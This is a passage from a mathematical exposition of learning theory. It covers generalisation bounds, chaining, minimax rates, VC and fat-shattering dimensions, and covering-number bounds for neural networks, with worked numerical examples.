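3. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Splitting the expression into its z′ part and its z part gives two terms, and each equals the average Rademacher complexity of L.

The average of G is therefore at most twice the average of R(L). If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes G by at most 1/n, and an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989 then keeps G close to its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

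E(f) − Eₙ(f) ≤ 2·(average of R(L)) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term doesn't depend on the class, and is 0.012 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Applying the same argument to the negative losses bounds the gap in the other direction. If changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most c times that amount, a lemma of Michel Talagrand's gives R(L) ≤ c·R(F), so it is enough to study the predictions.

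### Chaining

Suppose a class has k functions, and the root mean square of each one's values on the training inputs is at most r. Then

R ≤ r·√(2 ln k / n).

To prove this, write S_f for (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) and take any λ > 0. The average of exp(λS_f) is at most exp(λ²r²/(2n)), because the average of e^t and e^(−t) is at most exp(t²/2). Since exp(λ·max S_f) is at most the sum of exp(λS_f) over all k functions, λR ≤ ln k + λ²r²/(2n). Dividing by λ and minimizing the right side over λ gives the result.

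Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, apply this to a single ε-cover. For functions with values between −1 and 1 they obtain

R ≤ ε + √(2 ln N(ε) / n),

where N(ε) may count functions by their gap on the training inputs only. The term ε allows for a remainder, the difference between f and its neighbour in the cover, that matches the random signs perfectly. As Ma and colleagues point out, this rarely happens. The remainders are themselves a class of small functions, and we can cover them too.

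Chaining repeats this at accuracies 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Let f_j be the member nearest to f in a smallest cover at accuracy 2^(−j). At accuracy 1 the zero function is a cover by itself, so f₀ = 0. For any J,

f = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_J − f_{J−1}) + (f − f_J).

Both f_j and f_{j−1} are close to f, so the link f_j − f_{j−1} has size at most 2^(−j) + 2^(−j+1) = 3·2^(−j). There are at most N(2^(−j))² different links at level j, one for each pair of cover members. The finite-class bound therefore limits the contribution of level j to 6·2^(−j)·√(ln N(2^(−j))/n), and altogether

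R ≤ 2^(−J) + 6·Σ 2^(−j)·√( ln N(2^(−j)) / n ), with j running from 1 to J.

The finer covers have many more members, but their links are short. With a single cover, the full count N(ε) applies to functions of size 1.

Because N(ε) grows as ε shrinks, each term of the sum is at most 12 times the integral of √(ln N(ε)/n) from 2^(−j−1) to 2^(−j). This gives Dudley's entropy integral, here with a lower cut-off τ > 0 that we can choose freely:

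R ≤ 4τ + 12·∫ √( ln N(ε) / n ) dε, with ε running from τ to 1.

Dudley's integral starts at zero and is infinite for very rich classes. Schreuder credits the version with a cut-off to 2010 work by Nathan Srebro and colleagues. This version stops the chain at accuracy τ and uses a worst-case bound only for the small remainder.

The Lipschitz functions on the unit interval with constant 1 and f(0) = 0 are a good test case because their metric entropy is exactly 1/ε − 1 bits when 1/ε is a whole number. Adding up the links directly gives R ≤ 8.6/√n. The integral gives a looser bound, 20/√n, but takes only one line to calculate.

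| Examples n | Best single cover | Chaining, links added directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 0.0086 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.00086 |

At 10,000 examples chaining hardly helps. The difference comes from the exponent, since the bound from a single cover shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

### The threshold at d = 2s

The metric entropy of a smoothness class is of order ε^(−d/s), so ln N(ε) ≤ A·ε^(−d/s) for some constant A. The integrand in Dudley's bound is then √(A/n)·ε^(−d/(2s)), and its integral down to zero is finite exactly when d is less than 2s. In that case we can let τ go to zero, and

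R ≤ 12 · 2s/(2s − d) · √(A/n).

If d is greater than 2s, most of the integral comes from the finest scales, and the cut-off matters. The best choice is τ = (9A/n)^(s/d), which gives

R ≤ 4 · d/(d − 2s) · (9A/n)^(s/d).

At d = 2s exactly, the bound is of order ln(n)/√n.

For functions of ten inputs, with A = 1 for illustration, the bound for s = 6 is 72/√n. This is 0.072 at a million examples, and halving it takes four times as many examples. For s = 1 the bound is about 6.2·n^(−1/10), or 1.6 at a million examples, which is uninformative for functions with values between −1 and 1. It falls below 1 only after 88 million examples, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

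Schreuder proves these three regimes for every distribution on a bounded convex set. The constant 12 in the finite-sample version should be 24, because the proof omits the factor of 2 from symmetrisation. For s = 1, the largest gap over the class is essentially the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

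The slow rate comes from the class of Lipschitz functions itself, not from a weakness in chaining. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training input, capped at 1. This function is Lipschitz with constant 1 and is zero on every training input, but its average on new inputs can be large. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube. A ball of radius r has volume at most 2.55·r¹⁰, so balls of radius r around 10,000 training inputs cannot cover the cube until r reaches about 0.36. It follows that f averages at least 0.33 on new inputs. With a million training inputs, it averages at least 0.21.

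For other values of s, we can cut the cube into at least 2n cells. At least half of them contain none of the n training inputs. Placing a smooth bump in each of these empty cells gives a function that vanishes on the training set but has an average of order n^(−s/d), so no uniform bound for the class can shrink faster than this.

The same threshold governs the central limit theorem. For a single function, √n times the gap approaches a normal distribution. A class is called Donsker if this holds jointly for all its functions and the limit is a bounded and continuous Gaussian process on the class. Nickl (2006), in *Empirical and Gaussian processes on Besov classes*, shows that balls in Besov spaces are not Donsker when s is less than d/2, for any distribution with a bounded density that stays above some positive constant on an open set. The proof uses Sudakov's inequality, which gives a lower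 bound where Dudley's gives an upper bound. For every ε, the typical maximum of a Gaussian process on a class is at least a constant times ε·√(ln N(ε)). When s is less than d/2, the entropy exponent d/s exceeds 2, so this quantity grows without limit as ε shrinks and the limiting process cannot be bounded.

On the whole of d-dimensional space, smoothness above d/2 is not always enough. The functions must also be small far from the origin, or the distribution must rarely produce distant inputs. For Besov classes that bound an average of the p-th power with p greater than 2, Nickl requires a moment condition on the distribution and shows that this condition cannot be weakened.

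### Squared error and the minimax rate

A uniform bound must hold even for the worst function in the class, which may be one that no sensible method would pick. For squared error, a more direct argument gives better rates. Suppose y = f₀(x) + noise, where f₀ is an unknown function in the class and the noise is normal with variance σ². Suppose also that a learner is given a finite list of N functions that includes f₀ and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data.

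Take a function g on the list whose gap to f₀ on the training inputs is r. The sum of squares for g exceeds the sum for f₀ by nr² plus a random term, which has mean zero and standard deviation 2σr√n. The probability that g does at least as well as f₀ is therefore at most exp(−nr²/(8σ²)). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, f₀ beats every function with

r² > 8σ²·ln(N/δ)/n.

For a million functions, n = 10,000, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.00013. It shrinks like 1/n, whereas the uniform bound for a finite class shrinks like 1/√n. The improvement comes from the factor r in the standard deviation. Functions close to f₀ have almost the same errors as f₀, so they can gain only a small advantage by chance.

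For an infinite class the learner can search an ε-cover. If f₀ is within ε of the cover but not in it, a similar comparison adds a multiple of ε², so the squared error is at most a constant times

ε² + ln N(ε)/n.

The two terms balance at the accuracy εₙ for which εₙ² = ln N(εₙ)/n. For a smoothness class this means εₙ² = A·εₙ^(−d/s)/n, so the squared error is of order

εₙ² ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

No method can do better, up to a constant factor, so this is the minimax rate of the class.

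| Inputs d | Smoothness s | Largest gap over the class | Minimax squared error | Examples needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as many |
| 10 | 6 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−6/11) | 3.6 times as many |
| 10 | 5 | ln(n)·n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 1 | n^(−1/10) | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |

### Yang and Barron's theorem

Proofs that no method can beat such a rate usually turn estimation into identification. Given a packing of M functions that are more than δ apart, a learner whose estimate is always within δ/2 of the truth could tell from the data which of the M functions produced them. Fano's inequality, from information theory, limits how well this can work. If all M functions are equally likely, the probability of a wrong identification is at least

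1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount that the data reveal about the function, measured in natural logarithms. Ildar Ibragimov and Rafail Has'minskii brought this inequality into statistics in 1977.

The hard part is bounding I. The usual method bounded it using the largest difference between any two functions in the packing, so it needed a special packing whose members were all about equally far apart. Statisticians had to construct one for each class, typically out of bumps. *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence* (Yang and Barron, 1999) removed this step by bounding I with a cover. Let the noise have variance 1/2 to keep the constants simple.

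1. For any single reference distribution Q of the data, I is at most the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution under one of the M functions to Q. This divergence measures the cost of describing data with Q instead of their true distribution.
2. Let Q be the equal mixture of the data distributions for the N(ε) functions in an ε-cover in the mean-square gap. Each function f in the packing has a neighbour g in the cover, and Q gives every data set at least 1/N(ε) of the probability density that g gives it. Using Q instead of g therefore costs at most ln N(ε).
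3. Using g instead of f costs at most ε² per example, so I ≤ ln N(ε) + nε².
4. At ε = εₙ the two terms are equal, and I ≤ 2nεₙ². If δ satisfies ln M(δ) = 4nεₙ² + 2 ln 2, Fano's inequality makes the probability of error at least one half. The worst-case average squared error of any method is then at least δ²/8.

The mixture Q also gives a method that attains the rate. The method starts with equal weights on all the functions in the cover, updates them by Bayes' rule after each example, and averages the resulting predictions. Its total excess loss over n examples is at most ln N(εₙ) + nεₙ², so its excess loss per example is at most 2εₙ² on average. A further step converts the averaged predictions into a function.

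The theorem for regression assumes normal noise, inputs from a fixed distribution and a common bound on all functions in the class. It also requires that, once ε is small enough, halving it multiplies the metric entropy by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. Smoothness classes meet this condition because their factor is about 2^(d/s). Under these assumptions, the minimax squared error is of order εₙ².

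The theorem determines the exponent, but the constants in its upper and lower bounds are far apart. The Sobolev class from the earlier sine example has metric entropy of about 1/(πε) in natural logarithms. For n = 10,000 and noise of variance 1/2, εₙ² is about 0.001, and the proof places the minimax error between roughly 0.000007 and 0.018.

Yang and Barron could derive rates for many classes from entropies that approximation theorists had already calculated. One example is the class of functions on an interval whose total upward and downward movement is at most C. These functions may jump, yet their metric entropy in the mean-square gap is of order 1/ε, as for Lipschitz functions, so their rate is also n^(−2/3). The theorem can also be combined with Lorentz's to show that if k terms approximate a class with error δₖ, the minimax rate is k/n at the k for which δₖ² = k/n. Each further term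 reduces the approximation error but adds about 1/n to the error from noise. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) still uses Yang and Barron's method for its lower bound.

The richness condition excludes classes with a fixed number of weights, k. Their metric entropy grows like k·ln(1/ε), so halving ε only adds a constant. For these classes, the method gives an upper bound of order ln(n)/n and a lower bound below order 1/n, while the true rate for regular models is 1/n. Lucien Le Cam in 1973 and later Lucien Birgé had avoided this problem with local entropy, which counts how many balls of radius ε/2 it takes to cover the part of the class within ε of a given function. For a class with k weights, this count is about the same at every scale.

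*On the minimax rate of the Gaussian sequence model under bounded convex constraints* (2022) shows that local entropy determines the minimax rate for general convex sets when one observes each coordinate of an unknown vector with normal noise. Local entropy is harder to calculate than ordinary entropy, but according to *On Least Squares Estimation under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2019), the two grow at the same rate in most infinite-dimensional examples.

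### When least squares misses the rate

The usual method is least squares over the whole class (empirical risk minimisation with squared loss), rather than searching a cover or averaging over one. In 1993 Birgé and Massart, in *Rates of convergence for minimum contrast estimators*, proved that least squares attains the minimax rate when the entropy exponent is below 2, that is, when d < 2s. When d > 2s, their theorem guarantees only a squared error of order n^(−s/d). For ten inputs and s = 1 this is n^(−1/10), compared with a minimax rate of n^(−1/6).

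To show that this loss can occur, they constructed a class of functions on an interval with smoothness α below one half. Each function is the constant 1 plus a broad wave of height proportional to λ and any number of narrow spikes of height proportional to λ². The true function is the constant 1. With high probability, at least an eighth of the training inputs are far enough from the others to each have their own spike. A least-squares learner can therefore use the spikes to fit the noise at those inputs, which lowers the training error by more than the wave raises it.

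Under the smoothness condition, spikes of width about 1/n can have a height of about n^(−α). The learner therefore accepts a wave of height about n^(−α/2), so its estimate is at least that far from the truth, up to a constant. The optimal distance is at most n^(−α/(2α+1)). For α = 1/4 and n = 100 million examples, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.046, ignoring constants.

The minimax rate depends only on the entropy at accuracy εₙ and coarser, but least squares can be influenced by much finer details. Searching a cover at accuracy εₙ prevents this, because the cover leaves those details out. However, the counterexample uses an artificial class, and Birgé and Massart did not know how least squares performs on the full smoothness class.

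*Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) later proved that least squares does attain the optimal rate on several rich classes, including bounded functions that increase in each of three or more inputs. *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) described finding general conditions for this as an open problem. According to *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021), least squares over a bounded convex class with an entropy exponent above 2 cannot reach the rate 1/n when the inputs are fixed in advance, even if the true function is simple.

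### VC dimension

Any two different functions with values 0 and 1 differ by 1 at some input, so an infinite class of them has no finite cover for ε below one half when distance is measured by the largest gap. On n training inputs, however, such functions produce at most 2ⁿ patterns of values, and often far fewer. For example, the functions on a line that equal 1 above some threshold and 0 below it produce only n + 1 patterns.

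Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a single number that controls this count. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible pattern on the set. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for thresholds on a line, 2 for intervals, and d + 1 for half-spaces in d dimensions. If v is finite, the number of patterns on n ≥ v inputs is at most

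C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, v) ≤ (en/v)^v,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The reason is that a set of patterns always shatters at least as many subsets of the inputs, including the empty one, as it has patterns. We can prove this by removing one input at a time. The patterns on the remaining inputs split off into one copy of each, plus a second copy of those that occurred with both answers on the removed input. A subset that the second group shatters stays shattered when we add the removed input back, so the two groups account for different subsets.

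One function for each pattern forms a cover on the training inputs at every accuracy, so the finite-class bound gives R ≤ √(2v·ln(en/v)/n). For v = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.126. In 1995 David Haussler proved that in the mean-square gap on any n inputs

N(ε) ≤ e·(v + 1)·(2e/ε²)^v,

which does not involve n. Chaining with this cover removes the logarithm and leaves a bound of order √(v/n).

The VC dimension depends on the worst set of inputs, however unlikely those inputs are, so bounds based on it hold for every distribution. A finite VC dimension is also necessary for such bounds, because if a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, then for any sample size n there is a distribution on which some function fits the training data and is wrong on most other inputs.

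### Pseudo-dimension and fat-shattering dimension

David Pollard extended the idea to real-valued functions in 1984. A class pseudo-shatters the inputs x₁, …, xₖ if there are levels t₁, …, tₖ such that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each input, some function in the class lies on the chosen side of every level. The pseudo-dimension p is the largest k for which this is possible. For a linear space of functions it equals the ordinary dimension. If the functions take values between 0 and 1 and n ≥ p, the covering number in the largest gap on n inputs satisfies

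N(ε) ≤ (en/(εp))^p.

The metric entropy thus grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, as for a class with p weights. But the pseudo-dimension ignores scale, since a function above a level by one billionth counts as much as one far above it. Lipschitz functions on an interval can be above or below the level 1/2 in any pattern at any number of inputs, if they stay close enough to that level. Their pseudo-dimension is therefore infinite and the theorem gives no bound for them, although their metric entropy is only about 1/ε bits.

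In 1990, Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced a dimension that again depends on scale, the fat-shattering dimension fat(γ). It is defined in the same way, except that the functions must lie at least γ above or at least γ below each level. For Lipschitz functions with constant 1 and values between 0 and 1 on the unit interval, neighbouring inputs must be at least 2γ apart, so the dimension is 11 at γ = 0.05. For smoothness classes, fat(γ) is at least of order γ^(−d/s), which can be proved using bumps of height γ. The metric entropy grows at the same rate.

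Noga Alon, Shai Ben-David, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler proved the corresponding theorem in the 1990s. For functions with values between 0 and 1, with v = fat(ε/4) and n ≥ v, a standard form of it bounds the covering number in the largest gap on n inputs by

N(ε) < 2·(4n/ε²)^(v·log₂(4en/(vε))).

They also showed that the generalisation gap shrinks to zero uniformly over all distributions exactly when fat(γ) is finite for every γ > 0. The logarithms and constants in the theorem make its bound on the size of a cover loose. For the Lipschitz functions above, with ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, v is 21 and the bound is about 7,200 bits. A direct construction, with five starting heights and ten pieces that each slope up or down, covers the class with 5 × 2¹⁰ functions, or 13 bits. In 2003 Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin proved a bound for the mean-square gap that does not depend on n. The metric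 entropy is at most a constant times fat(cε)·ln(2/ε), where c is another constant.

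## 1989 to 1999: the first covers of neural networks

The covers of smoothness classes record a function's values and derivatives at many points of the input space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A neural network is described by a finite list of weights, so rounding the weights gives a cover, however rough the network's function is in its inputs. The size of this cover depends on how much the function changes when a weight changes.

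### Rounding the parameters

Suppose p parameters, each between −B and B, determine every function in a class. Suppose also that changing every parameter by at most η changes the function by at most Kη at every input. Round each parameter towards zero to a multiple of ε/K. The function then changes by at most ε, and each parameter has at most 2BK/ε + 1 rounded values, so

metric entropy ≤ p·log₂(2BK/ε + 1) bits.

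For small ε this grows like p·log(1/ε). An example is the class of functions θ·g(x), where θ lies between −1 and 1 and g is a fixed function that jumps between −1 and 1 any number of times. Here p = K = 1, and 21 functions cover the class at ε = 0.1.

Linear predictors are the standard example, and the volume bound for balls already gives this rate for them. For ten inputs and weight vectors of length at most 1, the bound is 49 bits at ε = 0.1.

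Kernel methods extend linear prediction to infinitely many parameters. A kernel κ(x, t) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the methods use sums of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ·κ(xᵢ, x) and their limits. The squared norm of f is Σ aᵢaⱼ·κ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and a ball of radius R in this norm is an infinite-dimensional ellipsoid. If the kernel is smooth, the semi-axes shrink so fast that only a few of them matter at any given accuracy. Zhou (2002), in *The Covering Number in Learning Theory*, proved for the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − t|²/σ²) on the d-dimensional unit cube that

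ln N(ε) ≤ 4^d·(6d + 2)·(ln(R/ε))^(d+1)

once ε is small enough. This is the same growth rate as for analytic functions. Some earlier estimates assumed that the functions along the ellipsoid's axes have a common upper bound, and Zhou constructed an infinitely differentiable kernel for which they do not.

The constants are large, however. For d = σ = R = 1, "small enough" means below about 10⁻⁴⁵. At ε = 0.01, Zhou's more general bound gives about 14,500 bits, while the up-or-down construction for Lipschitz functions uses about 150. That construction applies because every function in this ball is Lipschitz with constant √2. Zhou's bound is smaller only for ε below about 0.00006.

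### A cover for ReLU networks

For a network, the main task is to find K. Take two ReLU networks of depth L and width W, with weights of at most B ≥ 1 in absolute value and inputs between 0 and 1. If corresponding weights differ by at most η, then, according to a lemma that Ou and Bölcskei use, the outputs differ by at most

L·(W+1)^L·B^(L−1)·η.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time.

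1. A neuron adds up at most W incoming values, each multiplied by a weight, and a bias. If the incoming values are at most M, with M ≥ 1, the result is at most B(WM + 1) ≤ B(W+1)·M. The inputs are at most 1, so the values after j layers are at most (B(W+1))^j.
2. Let D_j be the largest difference between corresponding values of the two networks after layer j, with D₀ = 0. The differences from the previous layer contribute at most WB·D_{j−1}. The differences in the weights and bias of layer j contribute at most (W+1)·η times the size of the incoming values. ReLU never increases a difference, so D_j ≤ B(W+1)·D_{j−1} + (W+1)^j·B^(j−1)·η.
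3. Divide both sides by (W+1)^j·B^(j−1). The inequality now shows that the rescaled difference grows by at most η per layer, so after L layers it is at most Lη.

Hence K = L·(W+1)^L·B^(L−1). For W = 100, L = 5 and B = 1, K is about 53 billion. For ε = 0.1, the grid for each weight needs a spacing of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so specifying a weight takes 40 bits. There are at most 50,500 weights, so the metric entropy is at most about two million bits.

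The generalisation gap is bounded by 2cε + √(ln(2N(ε)/δ)/(2n)). With this cover, it takes 70 million examples to bring the chance term down to 0.1, and the rounding term adds another 0.2 if c = 1. A finer grid is better, because reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the rounding term to 0.02 and adds only 3.3 bits per weight. The whole bound then falls below 0.1 with about 118 million examples, which is more than 2,000 per weight.

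Of the 40 bits, 33 come from the factor 101⁵, which allows for every layer amplifying an error as much as possible. Each additional layer adds 6.7 bits to every weight in the network. The following figures are for W = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Depth L | Weights, at most | Bits per weight | Total bits | Examples for a chance term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,200 | 19 | 0.38 million | 13 million |
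| 5 | 50,500 | 40 | 2.0 million | 70 million |
| 10 | 101,000 | 74 | 7.5 million | 260 million |
| 50 | 505,000 | 343 | 173 million | 6 billion |

The total thus grows roughly with the square of the depth. It also grows with the size of the weights, and raising B from 1 to 10 adds 17 bits per weight at depth 5. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most 2 to the power 1.6 million different networks of depth 5, which is already fewer than the grid contains. For deep networks, the cover can therefore contain more networks than fit in memory.

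### Unbounded weights

The argument fails if the weights have no upper limit. The functions x, 2x, 3x, ... are all ReLU networks, and any two of them differ by at least 1 at x = 1. The class therefore has no finite cover for ε below one half when distance is measured by the largest gap between two functions. It still has none if the outputs are capped at 1, because a network with large enough weights can rise from 0 to 1 within an arbitrarily short interval, and such ramps at infinitely many different positions form an infinite packing.

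*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) counts the patterns of outputs that networks of threshold units can produce on n training inputs, instead of rounding their weights. A threshold unit outputs +1 if a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Rounding weights to a grid fails for such units, even when the weights are bounded, because a tiny change in a weight can flip an output.

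Order the units so that each receives inputs only from earlier ones. A unit with k weights, including its threshold, has VC dimension k, so it can produce at most (en/k)^k patterns on n ≥ k inputs. Once the first unit's pattern is fixed, so are the values that it passes on for each of the n examples, and the same count applies to the next unit. Multiplying the counts for all u units, which have p weights in total, gives at most

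(u·e·n/p)^p

patterns. This bound involves neither the size of the weights nor, apart from the number of units, the depth. It also implies that the VC dimension is at most 2p·log₂(eu).

Let q be the error rate that one is willing to accept on new data. Baum and Haussler showed that

n ≥ (32p/q)·ln(32u/q)

examples are enough. If the network then classifies at least a fraction 1 − q/2 of them correctly, its error rate on new data is at most q, with probability at least 1 − 8·exp(−1.5p). For p = 50,500, u = 500 and q = 0.1, this takes 194 million examples. At that sample size the pattern count comes to about 22 bits per weight.

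The engineer Bernard Widrow had suggested using about ten times as many examples as weights for this error rate, or 505,000 examples in this case. Baum and Haussler reported that this rule of thumb seemed to work fairly well in practice, and called their own constant of 32 "undoubtably an overestimate."

They also showed that the dependence on p is unavoidable for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose a network has 2j hidden units, and 2jd points in general position in d dimensions are each labelled plus or minus. The rarer label has at most jd points, which we can split into j groups of at most d. For each group, some plane passes through its points and misses all the others, and two hidden units can detect the thin slice around that plane. The network therefore shatters all 2jd points, so its VC dimension is at least about the number of its weights. As a result, any learning method with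 fewer than a constant times p/q examples will, for some distributions, have at least a 1 percent chance of returning a network with an error rate above q. These distributions may be very unlike real data, so the result does not contradict the experience behind Widrow's rule.

In a further result, learning sets most of a network's weights to zero, and the sample size needed is proportional to the number of weights that remain. It depends on the size of the original network only through a logarithm, which accounts for the choice of which weights to keep.

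In 1992 Haussler extended the theory to units with continuous, bounded outputs. He covered the functions that each layer can compute and then, as in the proof for ReLU networks, followed the errors through the later layers. He used the pseudo-dimension of the units instead of a grid of weights, so the weights in the first layer could be arbitrarily large. For outputs in an interval of length 1, the metric entropy in the average gap is at most

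2p·log₂(2e·L·Λ/ε),

where Λ is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all layers after the first. Again the bits per weight grow with depth, and Haussler could not tell whether this was necessary.

Complexity bounds that don't depend on Lipschitz constants can be much larger. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that networks with continuous activation functions can have a VC dimension of order p², compared with p·log p for threshold units. But for ReLU and other piecewise polynomial activations, the VC dimension is only of order p·log p if the number of layers is fixed.

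### Choosing the size of a network

These results bound the generalisation gap of a network of given size, but they do not show what size to choose. A larger network can approximate more functions but needs a larger cover. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined the two effects for networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵢ·φ(aᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to k,

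where φ is a bounded Lipschitz function that rises from −1 to 1.

Barron rounded the weights to a grid, but limited the sum of the |cᵢ| to C instead of limiting each one. Suppose φ has slope at most 1 and inputs lie between −1 and 1. Let rounding change each bᵢ by at most η, the entries of each aᵢ by at most η in total, c₀ by at most Cη, and the other cᵢ by at most Cη in total. The argument of φ then changes by at most 2η, which changes the output by at most 2Cη. The changes in c₀ and in the other cᵢ add at most Cη each, so the output changes by at most 4Cη. Unlike the factor (W+1)^L, this bound does not grow with the number of hidden units.

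The network has k(d+2) + 1 weights, and at the accuracy that n examples justify, each takes on the order of log n bits. For least squares over the grid, Barron obtained a squared error of order

C²/k + (kd/n)·ln n.

The first term is the approximation error, from a theorem Barron proved in 1993 for a class of functions defined through their Fourier transforms. The second is the estimation error, which is the metric entropy divided by n. The two balance at k = C·√(n/(d·ln n)), where the squared error is of order C·√((d/n)·ln n).

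For C = 1, ten inputs and a million examples, and ignoring constants, the best size is about 85 hidden units, where the approximation and estimation errors are each about 0.012. The approximation error would be 0.1 with 10 units, and the estimation error would be 0.14 with 1,000. If C is unknown, the learner can choose k by adding to the training error a penalty proportional to the number of bits that describe the network, divided by n. Barron proved that this gives the same rate.

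### The size of the weights

Bounds proportional to p cannot explain why neural networks often worked well with far fewer examples than weights. Bartlett (1998) proposed in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. A shorter conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, contains the main results.

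Bartlett considered networks that classify by the sign of a real-valued output. Training usually pushes this output towards +1 or −1, so it is well away from zero on most training examples. For any fixed margin γ between 0 and 1, with high probability, every function in the class has an error rate of at most the fraction of training examples that it misclassifies or on which its output is smaller than γ in absolute value, plus a term of order √(fat(γ/16)/n), up to logarithms. The fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension because differences smaller than the margin no longer matter.

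Bartlett bounded this dimension with a sampling argument due to Bernard Maurey. Let f = Σ wᵢ·gᵢ be a weighted sum of any number of hidden units, where each gᵢ has values between −1 and 1 and the |wᵢ| add up to at most A.

1. Draw k units at random, choosing unit i with probability |wᵢ|/A and the zero function with any probability left over. Average them, with the sign of each wᵢ, and multiply by A.
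2. At every input the result has mean f(x) and variance at most A²/k. At least one draw is therefore within A/√k of f in the mean-square gap.
3. So k = (A/ε)² units, rounded up, approximate f to accuracy ε, however many units f has. Replacing each of them by the nearest member of an (ε/A)-cover of the single units adds at most another ε.

The metric entropy of the whole class at accuracy 2ε is thus about (A/ε)² times that of a single unit at accuracy ε/A, regardless of the network's width.

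The difference can be large for a linear predictor with d = 1 million inputs between −1 and 1. Here the units are the inputs, so step 3 needs no second cover, and the metric entropy is at most (A/ε)²·log₂(2d + 1). For A = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,100 bits, while rounding each weight separately, with K = d, takes 24 million bits. But the sampling cover grows much faster as ε shrinks, and it is the larger one below about ε = 0.0008.

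For two layers with unrestricted weights in the first, Bartlett obtained a fat-shattering dimension of order A²·d/γ², ignoring logarithms. Applying the argument repeatedly gives a bound for L layers. If inputs are at most 1 and the weights into each unit add up to at most A in absolute value, the bound is of order

(cA)^(L(L+1))·ln(d)/γ^(2L),

where c is a constant. For A = 2 and L = 5, the first factor is about a billion even if c = 1. The result is therefore a plausible explanation for shallow networks with small weights, and it supports methods that keep weights small, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. For deep networks it gives little unless A is close to 1 or below, a problem that later covers based on matrix norms try to reduce.

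Martin Anthony and Bartlett presented both kinds of bound in their textbook *Neural Network Learning* (1999). They motivated the second kind with networks of linear units. Such a network computes only a linear function of its inputs, however many weights it has, so adding weights does not increase its pseudo-dimension.

### Permuted hidden units

The grid also includes many functions more than once, because reordering the units in a hidden layer does not change the network's function. In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Shen (2023) used this to divide a bound on the covering number by the product of the factorials of all hidden widths. For a single hidden layer of 128 units, the factor is 128! ≈ 10²¹⁵.

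Learning bounds, however, depend on the logarithm of the covering number, which the factorials reduce only slightly. In the worked example with four hidden layers of 100 units, the factor (100!)⁴ removes about 2,100 of the two million bits, or 0.1 percent, and reduces the 70 million examples by about 73,000. Each hidden unit has 101 incoming weights, which take about 4,000 bits, while ignoring its position in the layer saves only about 5. The other constants in Shen's theorem are also larger than those of the grid, and with 100 inputs they add about ten bits per weight, far more than the factorials save.

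ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying all the incoming weights of a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. This symmetry removes at most one free weight per hidden unit, or about 1 percent of the total. Shen acknowledges that the improved bounds can still be vacuous for networks with very many weights. No other symmetry can help much for large W and L, since Ou and Bölcskei proved that the number of bits in the rounding cover is optimal up to a constant factor.

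## High-dimensional inputs: the exponential cost and the smaller classes proposed since 1993

Rounding the weights gives a cover of a network class for any number of inputs d. But the class is useful only if one of its networks comes close to the target function. If all we know about the target is that it has smoothness s, the number of bits needed to describe it to within error ε grows like ε^(−d/s), which is exponential in d. Since 1993, researchers have proposed smaller classes whose functions can be described with far fewer bits.

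### The cost for Lipschitz functions

At accuracy 0.1, the metric entropy of the class of functions on the d-dimensional unit cube with Lipschitz constant 1 is at least 4^d bits. To prove this, we divide the cube into 4^d cells of side 1/4 and let the height at each point be its distance to the nearest wall of its cell. This puts a tent of height 0.125 over every cell, and we can give each tent a plus or a minus sign. The function is zero on the walls and has slope at most 1 inside each cell, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1 for every choice of signs. There are 2^(4^d) choices, and any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell. They therefore form a packing at distance 0.2, and the bound follows from the inequality M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) with ε = 0.1.

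| Inputs d | Example | Bits at accuracy 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a curve on an interval | 4 |
| 10 | a table with ten columns | 1,048,576 |
| 784 | MNIST, grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | about 10^472 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10, colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | about 3 × 10^1849 |

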